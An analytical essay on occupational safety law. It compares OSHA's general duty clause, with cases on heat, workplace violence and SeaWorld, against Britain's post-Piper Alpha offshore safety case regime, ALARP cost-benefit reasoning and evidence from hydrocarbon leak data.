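OSHA's regulations treat an employer that complies with a specific standard as having met its obligation under the general duty clause for whatever the standard covers. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., recognized an exception in a 1987 case about solvent vapor inside partly built army tanks. If an employer knows that a standard does not protect its workers from a particular hazard, it must do more than the standard requires.

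That exception depends on what a particular employer knew, which is much harder to prove than a reading on an air monitor. Inspectors also cannot cite a company simply for exceeding a newer private limit, and Fairfax recalled sending several memos to remind them of this.

An outdated entry on a list can therefore leave workers worse off than no entry at all, because an employer that meets a solvent's obsolete limit has a defense. If the solvent had no limit, OSHA could rely on what the industry knows about it.

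### Heat

Heat is a good test of the clause because it is an old and well-known hazard. Federal researchers recommended a workplace heat standard in 1972, and California adopted one in 2005 after several farmworkers had died. OSHA counted 479 workers killed by heat between 2011 and 2022 and considers that an undercount. There is still no federal heat standard, so for most of this time OSHA has had to use the general duty clause.

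The clause worked badly in *A.H. Sturgill Roofing*, a 2019 Review Commission decision. A 60-year-old man collapsed with heat stroke in August 2012, on the first day of a roofing job, and later died. OSHA cited the employer, but the commission overturned the citation because, as Safety+Health reported, the heat index that day had not reached even the "caution" level on the National Weather Service's chart. The commission also found that OSHA had not shown the work to be strenuous. It remarked that the case showed how difficult it is to deal with heat without a standard.

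The weather service's chart is meant for the general public. It doesn't account for heavy work, or for the fact that people need days to adjust to heat and are most at risk when they start a job. Although a man had died of heat stroke, OSHA failed to prove that the heat was a hazard, because it had no accepted measure of dangerous heat for that kind of work.

In 2023 the commission rejected several heat citations against the Postal Service, this time because OSHA had not proved that its proposed remedies were feasible and would work. OSHA had lost *National Realty* fifty years earlier for essentially the same reason.

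OSHA has since tried to make such cases easier to prove without writing a binding rule. It began a national program of heat inspections in 2022 and revised it on April 10, 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *OSHA Refines Heat Enforcement Strategy While Federal Heat Rule Remains Pending*. The program now runs until April 2031. Occupational Health & Safety's *Federal Heat Safety Enforcement Program Extended Through 2031* (2026) describes new appendices that show how inspectors judge an employer's precautions. The program's recommended measures include shade, cool water, rest breaks and doing hot jobs at cooler times of day, according to the National Law Review.

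The program gives employers a better idea of what inspectors will look for and makes it harder for them to argue that they could not have thought to provide shade. But it only directs OSHA's staff. An employer that ignores it has not broken any rule, so OSHA must still prove all four elements.

A heat standard would remove most of that burden. OSHA announced in October 2021 that it was considering one and published a proposal in August 2024. The proposal would require employers to provide water and cool places for breaks once the heat index reached 80°F, and 15-minute paid breaks every two hours at 90°F. Inspectors would mostly have to show what the temperature was and whether workers got their breaks.

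Even a measurable threshold requires a choice of what to measure. On July 26, 2026, Las Vegas reached 111°F and Orlando 97°F, but the two cities had the same heat index warning because Orlando was more humid. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Heat Stress Standard and the Employer's Decision Dilemma* (2026) uses this example to compare the heat index with wet bulb globe temperature, which also accounts for sun and wind. The two measures can produce different rankings of which workers are in more danger.

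The heat rule has moved slowly under two administrations. OSHA held hearings in the summer of 2025 and accepted further comments until October 30. AIHA's *Regulatory Agenda Previews OSHA Actions on Emergency Response, Substance-Specific Standards* (2026) reports that the agency planned a supplementary proposal for December 2026 and a final decision for October 2027, though such dates often slip.

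In July 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would forbid OSHA to finalize its proposed heat rule "or any substantially similar standard", as quoted in Aggregates and Mining Today's *Bill Aimed at Ending OSHA Efforts to Finalize Proposed Heat Rule* (2026). The bill will lapse in January unless it passes first. Its prospects after that look poor, since Occupational Health & Safety's *The Future of OSHA and NIOSH in 2027* (2026) predicts that Democrats will control both houses.

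On Kaplow's theory, a hazard as common as heat should have had its own rule decades ago. It was probably delayed because writing a federal rule has become so slow and difficult. OSHA's flowchart allows five to twelve and a half years for the process, and updating the standard on floors, ladders and other walking surfaces took from 1990 to 2016. The benzene decision and the 1992 ruling made rulemaking harder by increasing what OSHA must prove. California has a heat standard, which suggests that federal procedure and politics are a bigger obstacle than the science of heat.

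### Violence and repetitive strain

OSHA also relies on the clause for workplace violence, which CDC's *OSHA's General Duty Clause* calls a recognized hazard in healthcare, and it has had some success. In 2012, a client with a history of violence stabbed a social service worker to death in Florida. The worker had already reported feeling uneasy about being alone with the client, and the employer had sent inexperienced staff on such visits by themselves. The Review Commission upheld OSHA's citation of the employer in 2019, within days of rejecting the one in *Sturgill*. OSHA could more easily show that the employer knew of the danger, and there were plausible remedies, such as sending two people.

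OSHA has been working on a workplace violence standard for healthcare and social services. In July 2026, the Labor Department moved the standard to its list of long-term actions, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026).

OSHA finished a standard for repetitive strain and lifting injuries in November 2000. EHS Insight's *The OSHA General Duty Clause* recounts that Congress repealed it the following March. The law Congress used also bars OSHA from issuing a similar rule without new legislation. The general duty still applies, so OSHA can still cite employers for these injuries. A general duty can thus preserve some protection after a specific rule fails politically, although OSHA has to prove the danger in each case.

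### Killer whales and inherently risky work

In February 2010 an orca named Tilikum killed Dawn Brancheau, a trainer at SeaWorld in Orlando. The whale had been involved in two earlier deaths. OSHA cited the company under the general duty clause and proposed that trainers stay behind barriers or keep a minimum distance from the whales during shows.

SeaWorld argued that its trainers had accepted the risk and knew how to control it. In *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014), the appeals court in Washington upheld the citation two to one. SeaWorld's incident reports and its special precautions for Tilikum showed it recognized the hazard. The company had also kept trainers out of the water during shows since Brancheau's death, so it had trouble arguing that greater distance was infeasible. The majority refused to treat a worker's acceptance of risk as a defense, noting that construction, logging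 and firefighting are dangerous too.

Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, dissented. He argued that danger is part of the appeal of many sports and shows, and that Congress could not have silently given the Labor Department power to ban punt returns in football or speeding in car races. He also called it paternalistic to protect adults who choose such work. Keller and Heckman's *Applying OSHA's General Duty Clause*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the whale show continued, with playful contact between whales and trainers under apparently safer conditions. This makes the fear that OSHA would abolish the performance less convincing, at least in this case.

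On July 1, 2025, OSHA proposed to adopt much of Kavanaugh's position. The text that OSHA (2025) drafted would exempt a hazard if it met three conditions:

- It arises from an activity that is integral to a professional or performance-based occupation.
- The employer cannot eliminate it without fundamentally altering or prohibiting the activity.
- The employer has made reasonable efforts to control it that leave the nature of the activity unchanged.

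The draft names six sectors, including live entertainment, animal handling, motorsports and combat training, but notes that others may qualify.

OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025) based the proposal mainly on recent Supreme Court decisions that require clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic and political significance. One of those decisions blocked OSHA's COVID-19 vaccination and testing rule in 2022. OSHA expected the proposal to have a small effect. It estimated that the exemption would apply to about 1,500 employees and save employers roughly $514,000 a year, assuming each affected employer would save $1,000. Mondaq's *OSHA's Proposed General Duty Clause Modifications* likewise argues that the proposal is narrower than critics think.

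Lauren McFerran, a former chair of the National Labor Relations Board, disagrees in The Regulatory Review's *Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law*. McFerran worries most that the list of sectors is open-ended, since OSHA asked the public to suggest more and industry representatives were already encouraging their clients to do so. She sees little need for the rule, because officials who dislike cases such as SeaWorld's can decline to bring them, so the proposal would mostly restrain their successors. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official whom McFerran cites, doubts that the agency may narrow the statute at all, and notes that it counted employers' savings but not the cost of injuries.

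Some of the criticism is exaggerated. The Economic Policy Institute's *EPI comment on OSHA’s “Interpretation of the General Duty Clause” proposed rule* warns that at least 115,000 workers would be affected, but that is the total number of workers in the listed arts and sports occupations, and OSHA expected the exemption to reach about 1 percent of them. The third condition would also leave employers with some duty to take precautions. The institute's stronger point is that the clause is the only federal protection many workers have from heat. If OSHA later decided that roofing in August was inherently risky, the exemption could greatly weaken that protection for roofers.

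OSHA did not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. The comment period closed on November 1, 2025, according to OSHA's *Deregulatory Rulemaking* page. Ogletree Deakins reported in July 2026 that the agency had scheduled an August public hearing on the proposal. However, the schedule that OSHA head David Keeling set out in *Hearing and Post-Hearing Procedures for OSHA's Proposed Deregulatory Rules* (2026) covers respirators, ladders and safety colors, but not the general duty clause.

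### Fair notice

Employers' lawyers object more broadly that the clause can penalize a company for breaking an unwritten rule. Constitutional due process entitles people to fair notice of what the law forbids. Brad Hammock, a former OSHA lawyer who now represents employers, gave Safety+Health the example of heavy lifting, where it is unclear whether the hazard begins with one lift of 40 pounds, one of 70, or ten of 20, or whether cutting a 50-pound box to 45 would make enough difference.

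Eric Conn, another lawyer for employers, argued that OSHA sometimes uses the clause instead of rulemaking, which would let companies comment. Fairfax replied that standards can take decades and that no set of them could cover every present and future hazard.

Courts have mostly answered the fair-notice objection by pointing to the word "recognized". If a company or its industry already treats something as deadly, a citation for it should not come as a complete surprise. SeaWorld raised the objection and lost because it already took the kind of precautions OSHA wanted with some, but not all, of its whales.

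This answer explains how employers know about the hazard better than how they know what to do about it. A roofing company may know that heat kills and still not learn how many breaks would satisfy OSHA until it receives a citation. The maximum penalty for a serious violation was a modest $16,550 in 2025, which limits the unfairness to employers but also gives a large company little reason to worry.

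### Hazards nobody recognizes

Because a hazard must be recognized, the clause also does not protect workers from a danger that neither the employer nor its industry knows about, unless it is obvious to any reasonable person. Workers who made microwave popcorn in the 1990s faced roughly this kind of danger. In 2000 a doctor reported that eight former employees of one Missouri plant had bronchiolitis obliterans, a rare and irreversible lung disease. Federal researchers traced the disease to vapor from the butter flavoring, particularly the chemical diacetyl. Regulators considered diacetyl safe to eat, and OSHA had no exposure limit for it.

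The company could have met every exposure limit on OSHA's list while its workers' lungs were being destroyed. The general duty clause would probably not have protected the workers either, because popcorn makers did not know that the flavoring was dangerous to inhale. The chemical company BASF had found in 1993 that diacetyl vapor badly injured rats' lungs, but it had not published the study. One supplier's private knowledge would hardly have shown that the popcorn industry recognized the hazard.

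Within a few years of the first diagnoses, the researchers had published their findings and OSHA could use the clause against plants that ignored them. By then, some of the sick workers had been breathing the vapor since the early 1990s. Unions petitioned for an emergency standard in 2006, and California adopted its own rule in 2010, but OSHA has still not set a limit for diacetyl.

If Congress removed the word "recognized" from the general duty clause, OSHA could penalize employers for dangers they could not have known about, and courts would lose their main answer to the fair-notice objection. Congress could instead require companies to look for unknown hazards and report what they find. The clause does not expressly require either. For example, it did not oblige a popcorn maker to test how the flavoring affected the workers who mixed it.

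## What did Piper Alpha change in offshore safety law?

Since 1993, British law has required offshore oil and gas operators to look for anything that could cause a major accident on their installations and present what they find to a regulator that can refuse to let them operate. The government introduced this requirement after 167 men died in the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. Its approach came from an earlier review of safety in ordinary workplaces.

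### Robens and the 1974 Act

In 1970 the government asked a committee under Lord Robens, who ran the state coal board, to review workplace safety law. The committee reported in 1972 that there was too much law. History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* cites the committee's count of nearly 500 sets of regulations. Recent ones had taken an average of five years to get from first draft to law, and one had taken fifteen. Many rules had little to do with how people got hurt. *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation* (Allison, 1995) cites the committee's example of 270 accidents on construction sites in 1966, only 19 percent of which involved a breach of the law. The committee also worried that so many rules encouraged people to think of safety as the government's job.

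The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 put a general duty first, requiring every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Unlike the American general duty clause, this duty is not limited to recognized hazards. The Act also created a single regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in place of several industry inspectorates.

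### Why offshore law stayed prescriptive

Offshore law was moving in the opposite direction. In December 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem sank in the North Sea and 13 men died. The government controlled offshore safety only through its licenses, and apparently could do little to a careless operator except revoke its license. An inquiry recommended a detailed code with legal force, but warned that generalizing about such a large and complex industry could be dangerous. Parliament passed the Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act in 1971, a year before Robens reported.

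Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, shows that the detailed rules came slowly. Officials issued eleven sets of regulations between 1972 and 1980. The first to deal with the substance of health and safety appeared in 1976, more than ten years after Sea Gem. Well-control rules came last, when several of the largest fields were already producing.

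In 1977 the government extended the general duties of the 1974 Act offshore but kept the detailed regulations. The division of the Department of Energy that enforced both also licensed oil production. Paterson calls this arrangement untidy at best and incoherent at worst. According to Allison, who later ran HSE's offshore division, the rules concentrated on structures and equipment because structural failures had caused the worst accidents in British waters, apart from helicopter crashes.

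The government had a chance to change course in 1980, when a committee under J. H. Burgoyne, appointed after a 1977 well blowout in Norwegian waters, published its report. Most members wanted to leave the Department of Energy in charge, but two dissenters warned that the regulator and the industry might have come to share the same values. According to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, the opposition's Frank Dobson said in a debate that Burgoyne had also recommended goal-setting and suggested that ministers had done virtually nothing about it. This was too harsh as a judgment of the government's response to the whole report, since Hansard (1981) lists 29 recommendations that it had at least partly carried out by December 1981. But the department still relied mainly on detailed regulations in 1988.

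### The night of July 6, 1988

Occidental Petroleum operated Piper Alpha about 120 miles northeast of Aberdeen. The company had designed the platform to produce oil, then added equipment to treat gas. This equipment produced condensate, a flammable liquid that was mostly propane. Two pumps, A and B, alternately injected the condensate into the oil pipeline. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) retells the accident from the findings of the public inquiry. Most of the physical evidence sank, so the inquiry could establish only the most likely cause of the first explosion.

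Pump A was out of service for an overhaul that had not begun. Under a separate work permit, a crew had removed the pump's pressure relief valve and put a metal cover over the open pipe. The Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018) explains that the crew could not refit the valve that evening because no lifting equipment was available. They suspended the job overnight. Staff kept suspended permits in the safety office, filed by trade rather than location. The valve was normally fitted one floor above the pump. The night shift knew about the overhaul but probably not about the missing valve.

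- **9:45 p.m.** Pump B stopped and the operators could not restart it. They apparently began to bring pump A back into use.
- **10:00 p.m.** About 30 kilograms of condensate escaped around the loose cover and exploded. The blast wrecked the control room and started an oil fire.
- **10:20 p.m.** The fire burst a pipeline carrying gas from Tartan, a neighboring platform. Gas poured out at about three tonnes a second.
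- **10:50 p.m.** A second gas pipeline burst. The explosion destroyed a rescue boat, killing two of its crew and six men they had just pulled from the sea.
- **11:20 p.m.** The gas pipeline to another platform, Claymore, burst. The main accommodation block slid into the sea with at least 81 men inside.

Tartan kept pumping oil into a shared export pipeline until about 10:40, and Claymore until about 11:00. A valve on Piper Alpha had not closed tightly, so some of this oil flowed back onto the burning platform and fed the fire beneath the gas pipelines. Macleod and Richardson think stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference. The gas pipelines held too much gas to empty in time.

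The fire pumps did not start automatically because the crew had switched them to manual to keep divers from being sucked in. Smoke and flames kept anyone from reaching the controls. The evacuation plan relied on helicopters, but smoke covered the landing deck within about a minute, and the platform's manager never took charge of an escape. Nobody managed to launch a lifeboat. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived, mostly by climbing down or jumping into the sea, and smoke killed most of the others.

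### Known hazards and untested combinations

Several of the failures involved hazards the industry understood well. In September 1987 a worker died on Piper Alpha in an accident that exposed the same weaknesses in work permits and shift handovers. The authorities prosecuted Occidental, but the company did not fix the system. Engineers also knew they could isolate a pump by inserting a solid plate into its pipework, and JPT, an oil industry magazine, notes that doing so would have prevented the disaster. On other platforms, crews switched the fire pumps to manual only while divers were working near the inlets.

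The way the accident spread better illustrates a hazard that arose from a combination. Occidental had put the gas equipment next to the control room and below the electrical power, the radio room and the living quarters. The original safety design assumed the worst accident would be a fire, and nobody effectively reconsidered this when gas made a large explosion more likely. Separate regulations covered firefighting equipment, lifesaving appliances and emergency procedures. An operator could work through each regulation without asking whether one explosion could defeat all three protections, or what the neighboring platforms would do if Piper Alpha's radio failed.

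Piper Alpha is therefore weaker evidence against detailed rules than people sometimes suppose. The general duty had applied offshore for eleven years and covered a badly run permit system, yet it did not prevent the accident either. Enforcement was limited under both kinds of law. Dobson told Parliament that the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, though the energy secretary, John Wakeham, replied that the total number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. More inspectors might have caught the permit problem under the old rules. But the inquiry found that the existing inspectors had paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety, so more visits of the same kind might have achieved little.

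### What Lord Cullen recommended

Lord Cullen, a senior Scottish judge, led the inquiry. His report of November 12, 1990, made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them that day. The central recommendation was to require the operator of every installation to submit a safety case and get the regulator to accept it. He also recommended that HSE take over from the Department of Energy, that operators audit their own safety management, and that goals replace most of the detailed regulations, with non-binding guidance on how to meet them. In Paterson's account, Cullen thought prescriptive rules encouraged operators to aim for compliance instead of assessing their own risks, and dealt poorly with interactions between components.

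The government had already issued some specific rules by then, including one requiring emergency shutdown valves on pipelines. The larger reform, the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992, did not take effect until May 1993. Operators submitted 216 safety cases by that November, and HSE had until November 1995, more than seven years after the disaster, to finish assessing them. In the meantime, workers depended on the old regulations, the general duty, the new valves and a larger inspectorate. According to Barrell's *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, HSE's offshore division grew from about 100 staff in April 1991 to 226 a year later.

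### The safety case regulations

Under the 1992 regulations, the operator had to demonstrate that:

- its management system was adequate to ensure that it complied with safety law;
- it had adequate arrangements for auditing that system;
- it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident;
- it had evaluated the risks and reduced them as far as was reasonably practicable.

Major accidents include fires and explosions, structural collapse, ship collisions, helicopter crashes and diving accidents. The case must also cover evacuation and a temporary refuge where people can survive until they leave. An offshore operator had to make an argument that HSE could reject. Barrell, then head of the offshore division, contrasted this with the British rules for hazardous plants on land, which at the time only required companies to supply information.

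The government has replaced the regulations twice, mostly changing how often operators must resubmit their cases:

| | 1992 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the case | HSE | HSE | HSE jointly with the offshore environmental regulator |
| Regular renewal | New submission every three years | Thorough review every five years | Thorough review every five years |
| Significant changes | Need acceptance | Need acceptance | Need acceptance |
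| Environmental damage | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The 2015 version implemented a European directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon blowout, and it covers all current British offshore oil and gas production. The 2005 version remains in force only for estuaries and other internal waters, where no oil or gas is being produced.

It is a crime to operate without a safety case accepted by HSE or to fail to follow the procedures in an accepted case, so operators in effect write some of their own binding rules. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) estimates that the 2005 changes cut the number of submissions for a typical platform over 25 years from 16 to 6. HSE wanted its staff to spend less time reading documents and more time checking platforms.

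Other regulations on fire and explosion, emergency response, wells and structural design still apply alongside the safety case. Allison estimated that the first three new sets of regulations would remove more than 80 percent of the old prescriptive law. Most of the new provisions set goals, but some are specific. For example, the Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996 still require emergency shutdown valves where larger pipelines reach a platform. Cullen had expected some detailed rules to remain.

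### How much safety is enough?

The test of what is reasonably practicable, or ALARP, comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner had died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave out a precaution only by showing that the money, time and trouble would be in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two clear-cut examples. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

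Operators usually don't need a cost-benefit calculation because they can follow established good practice. HSE does not let companies use cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less than good practice requires. Calculation is more useful for hazards that are complex or new. According to UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a summary of HSE's views circulated by a pipeline industry group, a company can rule out a measure if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". HSE has never fixed that factor, but in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* it tells inspectors to use at least 1, and possibly 2, when the risk is already very low, and at least 10 when it is close to intolerable.

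Suppose a blast wall costs £2 million and lasts 20 years. It reduces the annual chance of an explosion that would kill 50 people from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20,000. The workers already face a risk close to the tolerable limit, so the disproportion factor is 10.

1. The wall prevents (0.0002 − 0.00005) × 50 × 20 = 0.15 expected deaths.
2. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of one fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, so the benefit is 0.15 × £2,264,000 = £339,600.
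3. The cost divided by the benefit is £2,000,000 ÷ £339,600, or about 5.9.

Since 5.9 is less than 10, the operator must build the wall, and would have to at any price up to about £3.4 million. The wall would not be required under an ordinary cost-benefit test or with a disproportion factor of 3.

A real analysis would also discount future benefits and subtract the operator's own savings, such as less damage to the platform, from the cost. The probability is usually the most uncertain input. HSE warns that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If both probabilities in the example were ten times lower, the ratio would be 59 and the operator could leave out the wall. The calculation also omits any explosion that nobody has thought of.

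### Finding hazards that no rule names

The operator must identify every major accident hazard, including any the regulations do not mention. In one common method, the hazard and operability study, a team asks of each section of pipework what would happen if, say, the pressure rose or the flow reversed. The question about reversed flow covers the oil that ran back onto Piper Alpha. The operator must also consider how activities on the installation affect one another, which rules for individual pieces of equipment tend not to cover.

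*Safety Cases* (Wilkinson 2002) describes a 1970s platform that its owner had modified to take an extra pipeline. While preparing the safety case, the operator realized that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million on the problem. Another operator decided to build new living quarters on a separate structure 70 meters from the main complex. Wilkinson, an Australian government official who favored safety cases, chose these examples, so they show that searching for hazards this way can work, but not how often it does.

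The search for hazards depends first on what the operator knows and how honestly it looks. Workers can add a lot because they know how people actually do the job. On Piper Alpha, they could have pointed out that the fire pumps were on manual most of the time. The 2005 regulations require each safety case to summarize how the operator consulted workers. Workers may keep quiet if they could lose their jobs for speaking up, so a separate 1992 law protects offshore safety representatives from dismissal for doing their safety work.

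HSE then challenges the analysis and inspects the installation. Wilkinson notes that conditions on board often differ from what the safety case describes. HSE needs specialists who understand the technology and has to compete with oil companies to hire them. Reviews give everyone another chance to find what they missed. Adding gas treatment to an oil platform would now almost certainly count as a significant change, and the operator would need HSE's acceptance before making it.

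The legal duty covers only "reasonably foreseeable" events. This is broader than the American requirement that a hazard be recognized, because a competent analyst might foresee a hazard the industry has not yet noticed. But under HSE's guidance, if neither the operator nor the inspectors can think of any further sensible precaution, the risk counts as being as low as reasonably practicable. An operator can therefore satisfy the test while everyone overlooks the same hazard. When there is a plausible reason to expect serious harm but the evidence is very uncertain, inspectors can insist on a precaution even if the cost-benefit figures are inconclusive, though this helps only once someone suspects the hazard.

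## Did goal-based regulation make offshore work safer?

British waters have not had another accident on the scale of Piper Alpha since the safety case regulations took effect in 1993. Such accidents were already rare, so this is only weak evidence that the regulations made offshore work safer. If disasters had continued at a rate of one every 25 years, there would be about a 27 percent chance of having none in 33 years. Researchers have therefore mostly studied calculated risks and small leaks, since leaks happen often enough to count.

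### What operators predicted in 1995

HSE published *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) before it had finished assessing the first safety cases. Thirteen of the cases contained enough figures to compare the risk before and after the operators' planned improvements. The predicted deaths on these installations fell by roughly 70 percent, from about 4 a year to 1.19.

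These totals come from multiplying the number of people on each installation by an individual's yearly risk of death. One platform from 1978 had 155 people on board, or 310 counting those on leave. Its operator put the individual risk at 3.9 in 1,000 before the improvements and 0.83 in 1,000 afterwards, so expected deaths fell from about 1.2 a year to 0.26. This platform and two others from the 1970s accounted for 82 percent of the total reduction. The highest individual risk was on a small platform that workers visited mainly for maintenance, and its operator predicted no improvement.

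The figures are forecasts by companies that needed HSE to accept their safety cases. The starting figure of 4 deaths a year also looks high. The thirteen installations had about 8 percent of the offshore workforce, so the same death rate across British waters would mean about 50 deaths a year. Charles Woolfson, a Glasgow University researcher and critic of the regime, counted 400 deaths in 25 years, or 16 a year, including those on Piper Alpha. Either these installations were much more dangerous than average or the operators overestimated the risk.

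HSE answered such doubts by saying that many errors cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. They do if an operator overestimated both figures by the same factor, but not if it was too optimistic about what the improvements would achieve.

HSE also warned against giving the regulations all the credit. Companies were modifying the three old platforms partly for commercial reasons, and much of the industry had begun making changes soon after Piper Alpha. Aberdeen University researchers hired by HSE interviewed managers at 21 companies. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while ten of the other twelve mainly credited Lord Cullen's report. The regulations came out of that report, so their effects are hard to separate.

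The researchers estimated that complying with the regulations had cost the industry between £1.19 billion and £1.36 billion by the end of 1995, near the bottom of HSE's forecast. HSE had predicted benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years, mostly from fewer ordinary accidents, with only £1.1 billion from a lower risk of catastrophe. Companies could identify only small financial savings by 1995, although they all believed there were others they couldn't measure.

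### Leaks since 1995

The Piper Alpha disaster began with a small leak. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, used leaks of oil and gas, which the industry calls hydrocarbon releases, to look for a change in safety between 1995 and 2011. They combined HSE's release records with three databases of offshore structures and left out spills of diesel and lubricants. They then grouped the installations by type, location, water depth and age, and fitted this equation to the yearly counts:

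ln(expected releases) = *a* + *b* × year + controls + ln(number of installations)

The last term makes this a model of releases per installation, so that a drop in releases caused only by having fewer installations does not count as an improvement in safety. The controls are the four characteristics used for grouping. If *b* is negative, the release rate is falling.

The rate fell by 3.2 percent a year in the paper's basic model, and by 3.6 percent in a second model that allows the counts to vary more widely. Compounded over 16 years, that is a fall of 41 to 44 percent. The paper also reports a 21 percent reduction over the whole period, but that figure appears to be an average drop of 0.21 releases a year, misread as a percentage.

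Some control variables made a bigger difference than the passage of a few years. Installations in more than 100 meters of water had 70 to 112 percent more releases than those in shallower water, depending on the model. Installations 10 to 20 years old had 38 to 77 percent more releases than those under five.

The downward trend is less certain than it looks from these figures. When Acheampong and colleagues added the price of oil, the estimated decline became 0.8 percent a year in the basic model and 5.1 percent in the other, and neither was statistically significant. Oil prices rose over much of the period, so it is hard to separate the effects of price and time.

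The timing of the decline is a bigger problem for crediting the safety case. In a version that estimated each year separately, the release rate stayed within 8 percent of its 1995 level until 2004. It then dropped, and from 2008 to 2010 it was about 40 percent below that level. (The 2011 estimate is nearly five times the 1995 level, but it is so imprecise that it probably reflects a problem with the data.) Operators had written their first safety cases by 1993, so something else probably contributed to a decline that began more than ten years later. One candidate is an inspection program that HSE ran from 2004 to 2007 to check the condition of safety equipment, though HSE's power to inspect against an accepted safety case is arguably part of the safety case regime.

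The worst releases declined more clearly, from an average of 19 a year in the late 1990s to 3.6 by 2011–12. But the study cannot show what effect the regulations had, because its data start after the regime began and it has no comparison with the earlier years of detailed rules or with a country that kept such rules. It also lacks data on what companies spent on maintenance and where HSE sent its inspectors.

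Offshore Energies UK (OEUK), the industry's trade association, circulates HSE's more recent counts. The figures below come from its *Quarterly HCR Stats Q4 2023* (2024), its *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2024* (2025) and the 2025 edition of that report (2026). HSE has not validated these figures.

| Year | All releases | Major releases | Excluding those reported only under European rules |
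|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 75 | 2 | 51 |
| 2023 | 85 | 0 | 62 |
| 2024 | 92 | 0 | 62 |
| 2025 | 67 | 0 | 56 |

Hydrocarbon releases averaged 215 a year from 1992 to 2012. The long-term fall is probably real, but in 2014 and 2015 HSE changed how it classifies releases, and these totals do not adjust for the number of installations. OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026) lists 17 releases in the first three months of 2026. The one major release was 500 kilograms of hydraulic oil on Piper Bravo, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha.

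Recent inspection results are less reassuring than the accident figures. In 2018 HSE told the industry that its safety performance was stagnating (HSE, *Process safety leadership of offshore operators*, 2025). No offshore worker died in 2024, but HSE inspectors gave 30 percent of the topics they assessed a rating of poor or worse (summarized in Moore, *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards*, 2025). HSE estimates that 60 to 65 percent of releases involve the condition of equipment, according to Wilson's (2025) minutes of an industry meeting.

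Another main cause is failure to isolate equipment properly before people work on it, according to HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025). The missing valve on Piper Alpha's pump was dangerous for much the same reason. After more than thirty years of safety cases, operators still struggle to control a hazard they all know about.

### Deepwater Horizon and the American rules

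On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon was closing off an exploration well called Macondo so that BP could later produce oil from it. They tested whether the cement at the bottom would keep oil and gas out. The pressure readings were abnormal, but the crew and BP's representatives explained them away. Gas then rose to the rig and exploded, killing 11 people. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, failed to seal the well, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

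American rules at the time covered offshore equipment in detail, but they did not require this pressure test or specify how to interpret it. This omission supports the complaint that detailed rules leave gaps. But the industry already knew about the hazard, and had been trying to prevent blowouts for about a century.

The government responded with both kinds of rule. Within months it finished its long-delayed rule on safety management systems and issued an emergency drilling rule that required the pressure test. A fuller rule in 2016 added requirements for blowout preventers and the safety margin during drilling. The regulator relaxed parts of it in 2019. Between the blowout and the 2016 rule, operators also worked under updated industry standards and the regulator's guidance, and companies built equipment for capping a deepwater well.

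A presidential commission had recommended something like the British safety case, but the U.S. government chose management systems. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) compares the two. At least 12 specialists from Britain's HSE may spend several months on one safety case, and HSE's inspections last several days. American inspections usually take a few hours or a day and focus on equipment. Contractors do at least 80 percent of offshore work in the United States, but the regulator can require a management system only from the operator that hires them. North Sea regulators can require one from the contractors too.

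The National Academies committee thought the reforms had reduced risk overall. It also found that the available accident figures could not establish a trend over the decade, and that companies' commitment to their management systems was still uneven ten years after the disaster. Oil companies had meanwhile removed more than 1,800 old platforms from shallow water because the platforms no longer produced anything, and this also reduced injuries and minor spills.

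International comparisons are difficult because countries have copied one another. Bennear (2015), in *Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, found that the United States, Britain and Norway were converging on a mixture of strict liability, detailed rules and management duties. Each country adopted the management duties after a serious accident exposed weaknesses in its detailed rules. Bennear saw theoretical support for this approach, but concluded that the limited data cast doubt on whether it works better than detailed rules. Norway has relied on broad goals since the 1980s. Its regulator, Havtil, reports that the number of near misses that could have become major accidents has stayed about the same since 2013, with 34 in 2025.

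### Do operators write safety cases to reassure themselves?

Shortly before the 1997 election, Woolfson argued that oil companies used goal-based regulation to escape control. He said they dismissed any specific target as old-fashioned and "prescriptive", which left them free to decide how much safety to provide. After a government inspection of Piper Bravo, where 11 important safety valves had reportedly failed, officials asked the owners for a written reply within 28 days. Woolfson also suspected the industry of manipulating its injury statistics.

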